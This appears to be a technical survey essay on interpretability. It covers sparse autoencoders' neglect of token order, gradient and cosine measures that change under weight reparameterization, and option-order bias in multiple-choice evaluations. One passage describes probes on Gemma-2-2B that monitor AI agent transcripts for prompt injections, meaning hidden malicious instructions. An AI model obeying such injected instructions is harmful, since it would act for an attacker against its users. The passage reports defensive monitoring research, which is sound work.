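An SAE treats each token's activation as a separate example, but a language model carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations in a text are closely related. An analysis that ignores this can group the words of a sentence incorrectly, as Lubana and colleagues found with "The old man the boat". Their experiment doesn't show whether the error came from the SAE or from the method they used to read it.

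### The training objective ignores order

Let xₜ be the activation at token t, D the SAE's dictionary and zₜ the values of its latents, which the SAE computes from xₜ alone. For a text with T tokens, training minimizes

(1/T) Σₜ [‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)].

The first term is the reconstruction error. R penalizes active latents, for example by adding up their values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some SAEs instead limit the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest latents at each token, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest latents across a whole batch, so K is only the average number kept per token.

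Each term of the sum involves a single token, so shuffling the activations reorders the terms without changing the total. Shuffling the words before the model reads them, however, would change the activations themselves. Developers do shuffle activations in practice. For example, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their standard SAEs on individually shuffled token activations.

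Suppose a latent for biology has the value 2 at three of six tokens. The penalty is 6λ whether the pattern is 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 or 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0. The first pattern looks like a sustained topic and the second like a response to single words, but the objective has the same value for both if they reconstruct the activations equally well.

### What the objective assumes about text

Lubana and colleagues restate this in Bayesian terms. If the reconstruction error is a negative log-likelihood and the penalty a negative log-prior, training looks for the most probable latents given the activations. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the prior is

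P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ)).

The limits in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs also split into one term per token. A prior of this form assumes that the concepts at one token don't help predict those at another, and that the expected number of active concepts is the same throughout a text.

If a latent is active at 1 percent of tokens, and its activations are independent across tokens, the chance that it is active at ten particular tokens in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But a latent for biology should routinely be active at ten tokens in a row in a biology textbook.

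However, strong evidence can override the prior. If ten activations in a row strongly point to biology, the reconstruction term will activate the biology latent at all ten. A trained SAE may therefore show continuity even though, by the Bayesian argument, its objective doesn't reward it.

### How activations change over a text

Lubana and colleagues checked both assumptions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They estimated how many directions are in use at a given position by taking activations there from many texts, scaling them to length 1, and dividing 1 by the average squared cosine similarity between pairs. If the activations fall equally on four perpendicular directions, a quarter of the pairs share a direction, so the average is 1/4 and the estimate is 4. The estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text.

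Lubana and colleagues conclude that later activations contain more concepts, so an SAE with a fixed number of active latents may have too few and switch between sets of latents, as it does on curved features. But their estimate measures how much activations differ between texts, so it can rise even if no single activation becomes more complex. In the example with four directions, each activation contains only one concept. They also report that SAEs reconstruct activations and recover concepts less well as a text goes on, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

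The evidence against independence is stronger. The similarity between an activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier depended on the position in the text as well as on the distance between them. Lubana and colleagues also found that a weighted sum of the previous 500 tokens' activations could reproduce up to 80 percent of an activation's variance. Some of that is due to the number of vectors. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so 500 random directions would reproduce about 22 percent of the variance of a vector with no preferred direction.

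Luo and colleagues found the same dependence in individual latents of standard SAEs. After a latent had been active, later activations continued to point partly in its direction. The effect was still measurable 512 tokens later in ordinary documents, but it disappeared well before that in texts made of sentences from different documents.

### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer builds the predictable part from the codes of earlier tokens, using the current activation to decide how much weight each one gets. A standard SAE then encodes the remainder, the novel part. With zₚ,ₜ and zₙ,ₜ for the two codes, the objective is

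(1/T) Σₜ [‖xₜ − D(zₚ,ₜ + zₙ,ₜ)‖² + λR(zₙ,ₜ)].

The penalty applies only to the novel code, so the predictable code can use many latents at once and stay active from token to token. The method still assumes that the novel parts are independent over time, although one surprising word can easily make another more likely. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong.

The method also depends on the layer. The main experiments used layers about halfway through each model, but about 81 percent of the way through Llama, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that layers near the output discard context that is no longer needed. If so, the assumption behind standard SAEs may be right there.

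### The old man the boat

In "The old man the boat", "the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb, so the sentence means that old people crew the boat. Most readers first take "the old man" as a unit and have to start again. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence.

Lubana and colleagues grouped the tokens of garden-path sentences by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the tokens or groups whose codes are most similar. The groups followed the misleading reading when they were based on standard SAE codes, but the correct one, with "man" as a verb, when they were based on the predictable codes from Temporal Feature Analysis. Earlier studies had found that language models can parse such sentences, so a researcher who concluded from the SAE result alone that the model had misread the sentence would probably be wrong.

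For a larger test, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 garden-path sentences and an unambiguous control for each, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes within the subject phrase, the verb and the object phrase, and compared the averages by cosine similarity. A language model processes text from left to right, so at "man" it can't yet use "the boat" to determine which reading is right. They therefore reasoned that the code should be compatible with both readings, and expected the verb to be about as similar to the subject in garden-path sentences as in controls. They also expected the verb to be much more similar to the object than to the subject. The similarities between SAE codes changed greatly from garden-path sentences to controls, while those between predictable codes hardly changed.

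This stability is weak evidence that the predictable code reflects grammar. Replacing "old" with "sailors" should change a code that represents individual words, but a code that mostly ignores them will stay the same whether or not it reflects grammar. The clustering result is more informative because the two readings require different groups.

### Events in stories

The results for stories follow the same pattern. GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event and marked where each event began. Predictable codes were much more similar between tokens from the same event. Standard SAE codes and novel codes generally showed little similarity between tokens, even within an event. When Lubana and colleagues clustered tokens from a different set of children's stories, the SAE codes tended to group occurrences of the same word, such as "and", from different parts of the story.

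To measure this difference, they split the model's activations into a slow part and a fast part. They treated each story's activations as a signal over token positions, separated the low frequencies from the high ones so that each part had about half the energy, and compared both parts with the codes using CKA:

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
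| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Standard SAEs favor the fast part but retain some of the slow part. The predictable code scores high partly by construction, because a weighted average of earlier tokens usually changes slowly.

In one experiment, Lubana and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the codes represent. They assigned nine words to a 3-by-3 grid and gave the model a long sequence of steps between neighboring words. The model learned to predict neighbors, and its activations came to reflect the grid. The predictable code recovered the grid, while standard SAE codes recovered it only partly. Editing the last token's predictable code to represent a different word changed the model's predictions as expected for four of the nine words. Edits to standard SAE codes had essentially no such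 effect.

### Latents that change slowly

Two other methods keep the SAE but encourage some latents to persist across tokens. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserve 20 percent of the latents for high-level concepts, which they assume change little between neighboring tokens. They add a contrastive loss that is low when the high-level codes of two adjacent tokens are more similar to each other than to codes from other texts in the batch. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could achieve a low loss by keeping the high-level latents constant.

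On exam questions, probes trained on these SAEs' codes identified the subject and the particular question better than probes on standard SAE codes did, and they identified parts of speech about as well. The share of variance the SAE reconstructed fell by only 0.01. Choosing how long a concept should last involves a trade-off, though. In Pythia-160M, comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbor raised accuracy in identifying the question by 11 percentage points but lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 10.

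Persistent SAEs, the method of Luo and colleagues, learn how long each latent should last. Each latent j has a state h that combines its previous state with its new activation a:

hⱼ,ₜ = λⱼhⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ,ₜ.

The persistence λⱼ, which is unrelated to the penalty strength λ, is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. If a latent is active once, with the value 10, a persistence of 0.1 gives the states 9, 0.9 and 0.09, while a persistence of 0.9 gives 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The SAE reconstructs the activation from these states, so training raises λⱼ if carrying the latent forward improves reconstruction. Most latents were fast, and a few were slow.

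Luo and colleagues trained all these methods with the same number of latents and the same amount of text. The table shows the share of variance each one reconstructed:

| Method | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B | Parameters for Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.94 | 0.73 | 76 million |
| Temporal SAE | 0.93 | 0.70 | 76 million |
| Persistent SAE | 0.93 | 0.73 | 76 million |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1.1 billion |

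Lubana and colleagues had found no such disadvantage for their own method. On web text, its normalized error was 0.139, the same as a BatchTopK SAE's. They trained on twice as much text, which may explain part of the difference.

Persistent SAEs also have drawbacks. Automatic descriptions fit the slowest 1 percent of latents less well than the fast ones, scoring 0.79 for the slow latents and 0.89 for the fast ones on Gemma. About 500 latents have a nonzero state at any token, compared with 20 active latents in a standard SAE, although most of these states are small remnants that contribute little.

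Slow states also make it harder to tell what information the model itself retains. Luo and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to monitor transcripts of AI agents for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. They trained probes at the end of the suspicious text and applied them up to 350 tokens later. The performance of probes on standard SAE codes fell toward chance, while probes on slow states kept a clearer signal. But a slow state accumulates information from earlier tokens, so it may keep a signal that is no longer in the model's current activation. In a text assembled from four subjects, the average similarity between slow states was 0.57 higher within a subject than between subjects, compared with a difference of 0.03 for the same latents' activations before accumulation.

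Luo and colleagues also added a direction built from the slow latents to Gemma's activation at the end of the transcript. This shifted Gemma's answer about whether an injection had occurred more than adding directions from other SAEs did. Gemma can evidently use this direction late in a transcript, but the result doesn't prove that it had kept the original signal there.

### Averaging before encoding

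Another option is to encode a longer stretch of text at once. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026), an SAE reconstructs the average activation over one turn of a conversation. This can reveal concepts that a standard SAE misses. Suppose the topic of a 100-token turn is a feature with strength 1 at every token, and each token also has 20 other features with strength 3. An SAE limited to 20 latents per token will use all 20 on those features and leave out the topic. If each of the other features occurs at five tokens, its average over the turn is 3 × 5/100 = 0.15, while the topic's average is still 1, making the topic the strongest feature.

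In an example Der and colleagues chose by hand, a chatbot names 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the standard SAE's most active latents covered digits and numerical reasoning but not the mistake. However, averaging loses the detail of individual tokens. On single activations, the turn-averaged SAE had a normalized error of 1.80, compared with 0.16 for a standard SAE. Always outputting zeros would give an error of 1.

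Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained an SAE on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. In random samples of 1,000, 34.8 percent of its latents represented a concept that a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern couldn't explain, compared with 17.2 percent for a BatchTopK SAE trained on single tokens. They also looked for places where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. With cue words such as "wait" removed, the SAE trained on chunk averages found 66 percent of these places, while two token-level SAEs found fewer than 5 percent.

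### Is the context already in each activation?

Defenders of standard SAEs can reply that reading tokens one at a time need not lose any context, because attention has already mixed the context into each activation. On this view, the 80 percent overlap with earlier activations shows that much of the context is present at the current token, where an SAE can find it.

The results of Bhalla and colleagues support this reply. Their SAE uses neighboring tokens only during training. Like a standard SAE, it then computes each code from a single activation, but it recovers the subject of a text better. Single activations must therefore contain information about the context.

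Luo and colleagues found further support when they tried to improve a standard SAE's reconstruction by adding back each latent's activation from the previous token, multiplied by a learned weight. This removed only 0.4 to 0.9 percent of the remaining error. Each latent could contribute only along its own direction, so a more flexible correction might have removed more.

Equal reconstruction is weaker support because an SAE can reconstruct most of an activation's variance and still leave out a weak feature, such as the topic in the example with 100 tokens. It can also preserve the information but spread it over so many latents that no one recognizes it.

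### Is the SAE or the clustering at fault?

The garden-path result has at least three possible explanations. The SAE may have discarded the grammatical information. It may have kept the information in latents that have little influence on cosine similarity, so clustering missed it. Or the model may not have parsed the sentence correctly.

Probes could help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could train one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE codes to predict whether the ambiguous word is a noun or a verb. Both should use the activation or code at a token that comes after the ambiguity has been resolved. The test sentences should contain new words, so the probes can't succeed by memorizing vocabulary.

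| Probe on activations | Probe on SAE codes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | The SAE lost the information or made it hard to read |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The clustering missed it |
| Fails | Fails | The model lacks it, or stores it in a form the probe can't read |

Clustering the original activations in the same way would be a useful control. If the same misleading groups appeared, the SAE would not be their cause. Another test is to replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and ask the model who crews the boat. If it answers correctly with the original activations but not with the reconstructions, the SAE has lost information the model needs to answer.

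Luo and colleagues have already made a similar comparison for the subject of a text. They joined exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the subject at each token. The probes scored 0.79 on ordinary BatchTopK codes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.91 when they replaced each code with a running average over earlier tokens, without retraining the SAE. Much of the lower score on ordinary codes therefore came from reading one code at a time. Averaging might not help with garden-path sentences, because it would blur the differences between neighboring words that determine the grammar.

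Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used standard SAEs without clustering to study garden-path sentences. They used interventions to find the latents that influence how a model continues a sentence such as "After the woman moved the mail", where "the mail" could be what she moved or the subject of the next clause. These include one latent for subject nouns and another for object nouns. Standard SAEs can therefore contain grammatical information that affects the model's predictions, which makes clustering a plausible cause of the problem with "The old man the boat", though only a test on the same model and sentences could confirm this.

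## Which measurements change when only the way the weights are written changes?

A tool that reads one token or one direction at a time can miss something that the network uses. Other tools have the opposite fault, too little invariance. Function-preserving reparameterizations, which change the weights but not the function the network computes, show this most clearly. In transformers, they change two popular measurements: gradient size, which researchers use to rank components by importance, and cosine similarity between certain learned vectors.

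### What a transformer leaves open

An attention head multiplies each token's activation x by one matrix to get a query, xW_Q, and by another to get a key, xW_K. How strongly token i attends to token j depends on the dot product

(xᵢW_Q)(xⱼW_K)ᵀ = xᵢ(W_QW_Kᵀ)xⱼᵀ.

The query and key matrices therefore affect attention scores only through their product, W_QW_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_QM and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged. For example, M can double every query and halve every key. The query (2, 1) and the key (3, 4) then become (4, 2) and (1.5, 2), and their dot product is still 10. The value and output matrices can also be changed in this way without changing their product, and *GaugeQuant* does so when it rotates value vectors.

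Many recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The pairs rotate at different speeds, so a matrix M that mixes them no longer cancels out. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that each pair can still be rotated and rescaled. A head with 128 coordinates has 64 pairs, so 128 numbers stay adjustable, compared with 16,384 without RoPE. RoPE is not applied to the values or outputs.

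Other designs allow fewer or more rescalings. In some models, several query heads share one key head, so they must all use the same scale. The feed-forward blocks of Llama-style models multiply two projections of their input, and one of these can be rescaled channel by channel if the next matrix undoes the scaling.

### How rescaling changes a gradient

Suppose a head has a single query weight of 2 and a single key weight of 3, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit of their product. Each weight's gradient then equals the other weight, so the gradient is 3 for the query weight and 2 for the key weight. The same head can be written with weights of 20 and 0.3, because their product is still 6. The gradients are then 0.3 and 20, and the gradient's norm rises from about 3.6 to about 20.

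Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, works out the general case. If the gradients for a head's query and key weights have sizes g_Q and g_K, then multiplying the queries by c and the keys by 1/c gives a combined size S(c) with

S(c)² = g_Q²/c² + c²g_K².

S has a minimum of √(2g_Qg_K) and no maximum. Kim uses this to prove that the heads can be ranked in any order. If the target scores follow the desired order and all exceed every head's minimum, each head can reach its target with a suitable c, without changing the network's function. The theorem requires that every head can be rescaled independently and that neither of its gradients is zero. Heads that share keys can only be reordered as groups.

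Kim carried out this construction on one layer of DistilBERT, a small text classifier. Scales between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking of the layer's twelve heads without changing any predictions.

### Audits of trained models

Kim tested how often such changes affect decisions by rescaling the heads of trained models, checking that the outputs still agreed, and then comparing the gradient scores. The main experiment used scales from 0.125 to 10 and covered 66 cases, each a pair of weight matrices in one layer of a text classifier with twelve heads per layer. In the median case, only one of the three top-ranked heads was still in the top three after rescaling, little more than the average of 0.75 heads that two random sets of three would share.

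Rescaling also affects private training, which limits each example's gradient so that no single example has too much influence. In the median case, rescaling moved 20.8 percent of examples across the limit in one direction or the other.

The largest effect appears in pruning, which removes components to make a model smaller. Kim scored all 144 heads of an ELECTRA model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative, and removed the 22 with the lowest scores. Accuracy fell from 95.18 percent to 50.92 percent, close to guessing, when the scores came from the original weights, but only to 94.84 percent when they came from rescaled weights. The two sets of removed heads differed in just four places. Pruning with the original scores removed every head in the last layer, while pruning with the rescaled scores left two of them, which probably explains the gap in accuracy. Since the original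 weights gave the worse result here, a model's trained scales are not necessarily the right ones for ranking heads.

This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, and it came from the widest range of scales. Narrower ranges did less damage. For DistilBERT, Kim found these average overlaps between the top three heads before and after rescaling:

| Range of scales | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.79 |
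| 0.25 to 4 | 0.61 |
| 0.125 to 10 | 0.51 |

Even the narrowest range produced two pruned versions of a RoBERTa paraphrase detector that differed in accuracy by 17.89 percentage points. For RoBERTa on movie reviews, the same procedure changed which heads were removed but changed accuracy by less than one point.

Ordinary trained models are better balanced than any of these test cases. In eight public models, scales between 0.837 and 1.077 made each pair of matrices equal in size, and three passes of fine-tuning did not worsen the imbalance in DistilBERT. Kim removed the highest-scoring heads of RoBERTa in four rounds. Accuracy ended at 68.63 percent for both the original weights and a balanced version, and at 82.11 percent for a strongly rescaled version, so the model's natural imbalance seems to have mattered little in that test. The risk is greater after compression, because compression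 software often rescales paired weights so that the model can be stored with fewer bits. Gradient scores computed afterwards may reflect the software's choice of scale.

One could also object that gradients are facts about the particular set of weights a researcher studies. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, but point out that the conclusion covers only those weights until someone shows that it holds across random seeds and training runs.

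### Scores that stay the same

Kim tested several replacements for the raw gradient. The first three in this table selected the same top heads before and after rescaling in all 66 cases.

| Method | Procedure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Remove each head's output and measure how much the model's outputs change | Needs a separate run for each head |
| Size times gradient | Multiply the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient | Covers rescaling, but not changes that mix coordinates |
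| Balancing | Rescale each pair of matrices to equal size before computing gradients | Covers rescaling, but not changes that mix coordinates |
| Gradient of the product | Measure how the loss responds to changes in the product of the two matrices | Gives one score for the whole product |

The second method works because rescaling a weight changes its gradient by the inverse factor, so their product stays the same. In the head with a single query weight and a single key weight, weight times gradient is 2 × 3 = 6 for the query before rescaling and 20 × 0.3 = 6 afterwards. Attribution patching is unaffected for the same reason, since it multiplies the change in an activation by its gradient. If rescaling makes a key ten times smaller, its gradient becomes ten times larger. Gradients with respect to the model's input also stay the same, since they depend only on the function the model computes.

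Mixing coordinates is a particular problem for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds the product BA of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix. Each column of B and the matching row of A form one component, and some compression methods delete the components with the lowest scores. But BG and G⁻¹A have the same product as B and A for every invertible matrix G, so the importance of a component is undefined until someone fixes the coordinates. Suppose the product is the 2-by-2 identity matrix. If the columns of B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), deleting the first component changes the product by a matrix of size 1. If the columns of B are (1, 0) and (10, 1) and the rows of A are (1, −10) and (0, 1), the product is the same, but deleting the first component changes it by a matrix of size 10.05. Kim proves that the size of this change has no upper limit.

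A change in ranking can have little practical effect. Kim trained six LoRA adapters and rescaled their components without mixing them. Fewer than half of the twelve top-ranked components typically stayed in the top twelve, but when Kim deleted the lowest-scoring quarter of components, the median difference in accuracy was 0.34 percentage points on one task and zero on the other.

A score that stays the same under rewriting is not necessarily useful. Balancing made both versions of the ELECTRA model lose the same heads, but the shared choice could still harm accuracy. Bento offers an example of a score that is both stable and informative. It measures how much a head's combined query-key matrix changes with the distance between tokens, relative to its value at distance zero:

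ρ = average over distances Δ of ‖W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K − W_QᵀW_K‖² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖².

Here R(Δ) is the RoPE rotation for distance Δ, and the matrices are the transposes of those used above. The score can be computed without input text. Bento compared it with how strongly each head acts as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps copy what came next. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74, so induction heads tend to have query-key matrices that depend little on position. The score is still not fully invariant, because a change to the weights that adds the same constant to all of a token's attention scores can alter ρ without changing where the token attends.

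### Flat minima and saliency maps

The problem was known before it was raised about attention heads. One explanation for why some networks do well on new data is that training reached a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. As Kim recounts, Dinh and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that reparameterization can undermine such claims. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and has the loss (ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and a loss of zero, but the largest curvature of the loss at these points, 2(a² + b²), is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. Raw curvature therefore can't explain how well the function generalizes, although a measure that corrects for the scale of the weights might.

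Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that influenced a network's output, have a related problem. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2019), Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to the inputs and changed the network to cancel it. The outputs stayed the same, but some saliency methods gave different maps. Suppose a network doubles a pixel's brightness, turning 3 into 6. A second network receives the pixel with 10 added, doubles it and subtracts 20, which also gives 6. The gradient is 2 in both networks, but gradient times input is 6 in the first and 26 in the second. Unlike multiplying a gradient by the weight, which keeps the score unchanged under rescaling, multiplying by the input makes the score depend on which brightness counts as zero.

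### Cosine similarity in recommender systems

Stretching one axis more than another changes cosine similarity. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied what this means for recommender systems that learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two vectors. Practitioners often use the cosine between two items' vectors to judge how similar the items are.

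Stretching the items' first axis tenfold and shrinking the users' first axis to match preserves every prediction:

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Item 2 | (1, −1) | (10, −1) |
| A user | (3, 2) | (0.3, 2) |
| Predicted interest in items 1 and 2 | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 |
| Cosine between the items | 0 | 0.98 |

Shrinking the items' first axis tenfold instead gives a cosine of −0.98. The two items can therefore look unrelated, nearly identical or nearly opposite in the same model.

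Whether training leaves this choice open depends on how it penalizes large values. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. The first applies to the product of the user and item matrices, which stretching doesn't change, so every version is an equally good solution. For a model with as many dimensions as items, they found one solution in which the cosine between any two different items is zero. The second penalty applies to each matrix separately. In the table, the squared lengths of the three vectors add up to 17 in the original version and about 206 in the rewritten one, so the original would have the smaller penalty. This penalty leaves only rotations open, and rotations don't change cosines, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues note that they may still not be the best measure of what the items have in common.

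*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the calculation but attributes the problem to the training objective rather than to cosine similarity. Many modern systems, such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, rescale every vector to length 1 during training. Stretching an axis would generally change those lengths, so the vectors in these systems cannot be stretched freely. Rescaling the vectors only after training does not fix the problem, because (10, 1) and (10, −1) still point in nearly the same direction.

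Normalization removes the freedom to rescale the axes for most realistic data, but Bouhsine's proof omits an exception that arises when the items are not varied enough. If the only items are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5. Adding an item at (1, 0) rules out this rescaling, because that item's length would become 1.22.

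### Cosines between keys

Transformers have the same ambiguity inside their attention heads. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some of the keys a model has stored for earlier tokens, based on their cosine similarity to other keys in the same head. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can have different cosines between keys, so KeyDiff could discard different tokens. Even with RoPE, each pair of coordinates can still be scaled separately, and scaling one pair more than another changes the angles between keys. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works well, but they object to using these cosines to explain how the model computes.

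Rewriting a head's queries and keys doesn't change cosine similarities in the residual stream, because it leaves the stream itself untouched. The stream can also be rotated, but rotation preserves cosines. Stretching one of its axes would change them, but later weights generally can't compensate for stretching because it changes the overall size by which LayerNorm divides. Comparisons between the subspaces of the stream that different heads read are also unaffected, since multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix changes a head's queries but not the subspace from which it computes them.

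### A geometry for the output layer

A language model gives word y in context x a probability proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's unembedding vector. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that replacing γ with Aγ and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ preserves every probability, for any invertible matrix A. This replacement can change the angles between unembedding vectors, so the training objective does not determine those angles.

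A model's output probabilities may determine whether it represents a concept linearly. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

Park and colleagues propose to settle the angles by appealing to meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one under which separable concepts are at right angles. Its formula, as *Concepts Whisper* (2026) gives it, is

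⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where Σ is the average of γγᵀ over the vocabulary. If A changes the coordinates, u, v and Σ become Au, Av and AΣAᵀ, and the matrices cancel, so the result stays the same.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of those four words, with these unembedding vectors:

| Word | Vector | Change in logit from adding (1, 1) | Change in logit from adding (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (−2, −1) | −3 | −1 |
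| queen | (0, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| roi | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| reine | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The step from "king" to "queen" is (2, 0) and the step from "king" to "roi" is (2, 2). Their ordinary cosine is 0.71, which suggests that being feminine and being French are related. Adding the French direction, (1, 1), to the final activation makes French words more likely, but it also favors "reine" over "roi". In this example Σ⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the causal inner product of the two steps is 0. Multiplying (1, 1) by Σ⁻¹ gives (0, 1), and adding that instead raises both French words equally. Park and colleagues prove that, given enough separable concepts, a causal inner product always converts the direction that distinguishes a concept's words into the one that steers the concept without disturbing the others.

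"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" estimates its inner product from the vocabulary by assuming that separable concepts are unrelated across randomly chosen words. For example, knowing that a word is French does little to help predict whether it is feminine. The paper reports that the resulting vectors can be used to both measure and steer concepts in LLaMA-2.

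According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 critique, the reported orthogonalities appear "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". One reason is that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. The survey by Lee and colleagues adds that whitening, which multiplies vectors by Σ^(−1/2), can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even if no concepts are causally separable. A near-zero inner product is therefore weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. Steering one concept and checking that others stay the same is a more demanding test.

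Other results are mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on an unembedding matrix found meaningful features only after whitening. But *Concepts Whisper*, which tested 17 models and four language pairs, found no benefit from using the directions that the causal inner product singles out to transfer concepts between languages. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that ordinary angles capture some semantic structure in LLaMA-2, even though the training objective does not single them out. This suggests that training doesn't choose at random among equivalent versions of the weights.

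Lee and colleagues stress that the theory applies only to the last layer, because it starts from the formula for output probabilities. Researchers who use it to justify a choice of geometry for earlier layers need separate evidence.

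## Do evaluations assume that order and wording make no difference?

Tests that look only at a model's answers also assume that some changes make no difference. A multiple-choice score measures knowledge only if the order and letters of the options don't affect which one the model picks. A model that judges two answers should reach the same verdict whichever comes first, and a test with a single prompt template assumes that another layout would give the same result. If the order does affect the model, a test that reports one score regardless of order is more invariant than the model.

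### A model that picks A when unsure

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. It knows 60 of the answers and picks A on the other 40 questions. The correct answer is A for 40 percent of the questions and D for 15 percent, both on the whole test and among the 40 questions the model can't answer. The model gets 16 of those 40 right by luck and scores 76. A second model that knows the same 60 answers but picks D when unsure gets only 6 more right and scores 66.

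With the options shuffled at random, both models score 70 on average. Rotating the options through the four letters, so that each option appears once under every letter, makes the average exactly 70:

| Option moved to A | Lucky guesses | First model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A (original order) | 16 | 76 |
| B | 8 | 68 |
| C | 10 | 70 |
| D | 6 | 66 |
| Average | 10 | 70 |

Models that write multiple-choice tests may put the correct answer in some positions more often than others. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that LLaMA models favored A for the correct answer in two of the paper's settings, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to prefer B. Nearly all the models made D the correct answer too rarely.

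### Option order and option letters

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. Knowing the correct answers, they looked for the best and worst order of the options for each question. The table gives the resulting accuracies in percent:

| Questions | GPT-4, usual order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, usual order | InstructGPT, worst to best |
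|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 84.3 | 71.7–94.6 | 72.3 | 48.3–91.4 |
| Logical deduction | 92.3 | 84.2–97.3 | 64.0 | 24.6–98.7 |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0 | 27.0–80.0 | 33.0 | 2.0–72.0 |
| High school chemistry | 71.9 | 48.3–90.1 | 44.8 | 16.3–82.8 |
| Professional law | 66.1 | 53.4–78.2 | 48.6 | 23.7–74.3 |

No ordinary test would produce these extremes, because they require choosing the order separately for each question. The model that picks A when unsure could score anywhere from 60 to 100. The width of the range mostly indicates how many answers depend on the order. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that answers depend on the order when a model is unsure between its top choices, and the ranges were indeed wider where the models made more errors.

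Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models by moving every correct answer to the same letter. On a broad set of exam questions, LLaMA-30B scored 53.1 percent with the original order, 68.2 percent with all correct answers under A, and 41.2 percent with all of them under D. GPT-3.5 scored 67.2 percent with the original order and 65.3 percent with all correct answers under A, so moving the answers to A put LLaMA-30B ahead of GPT-3.5.

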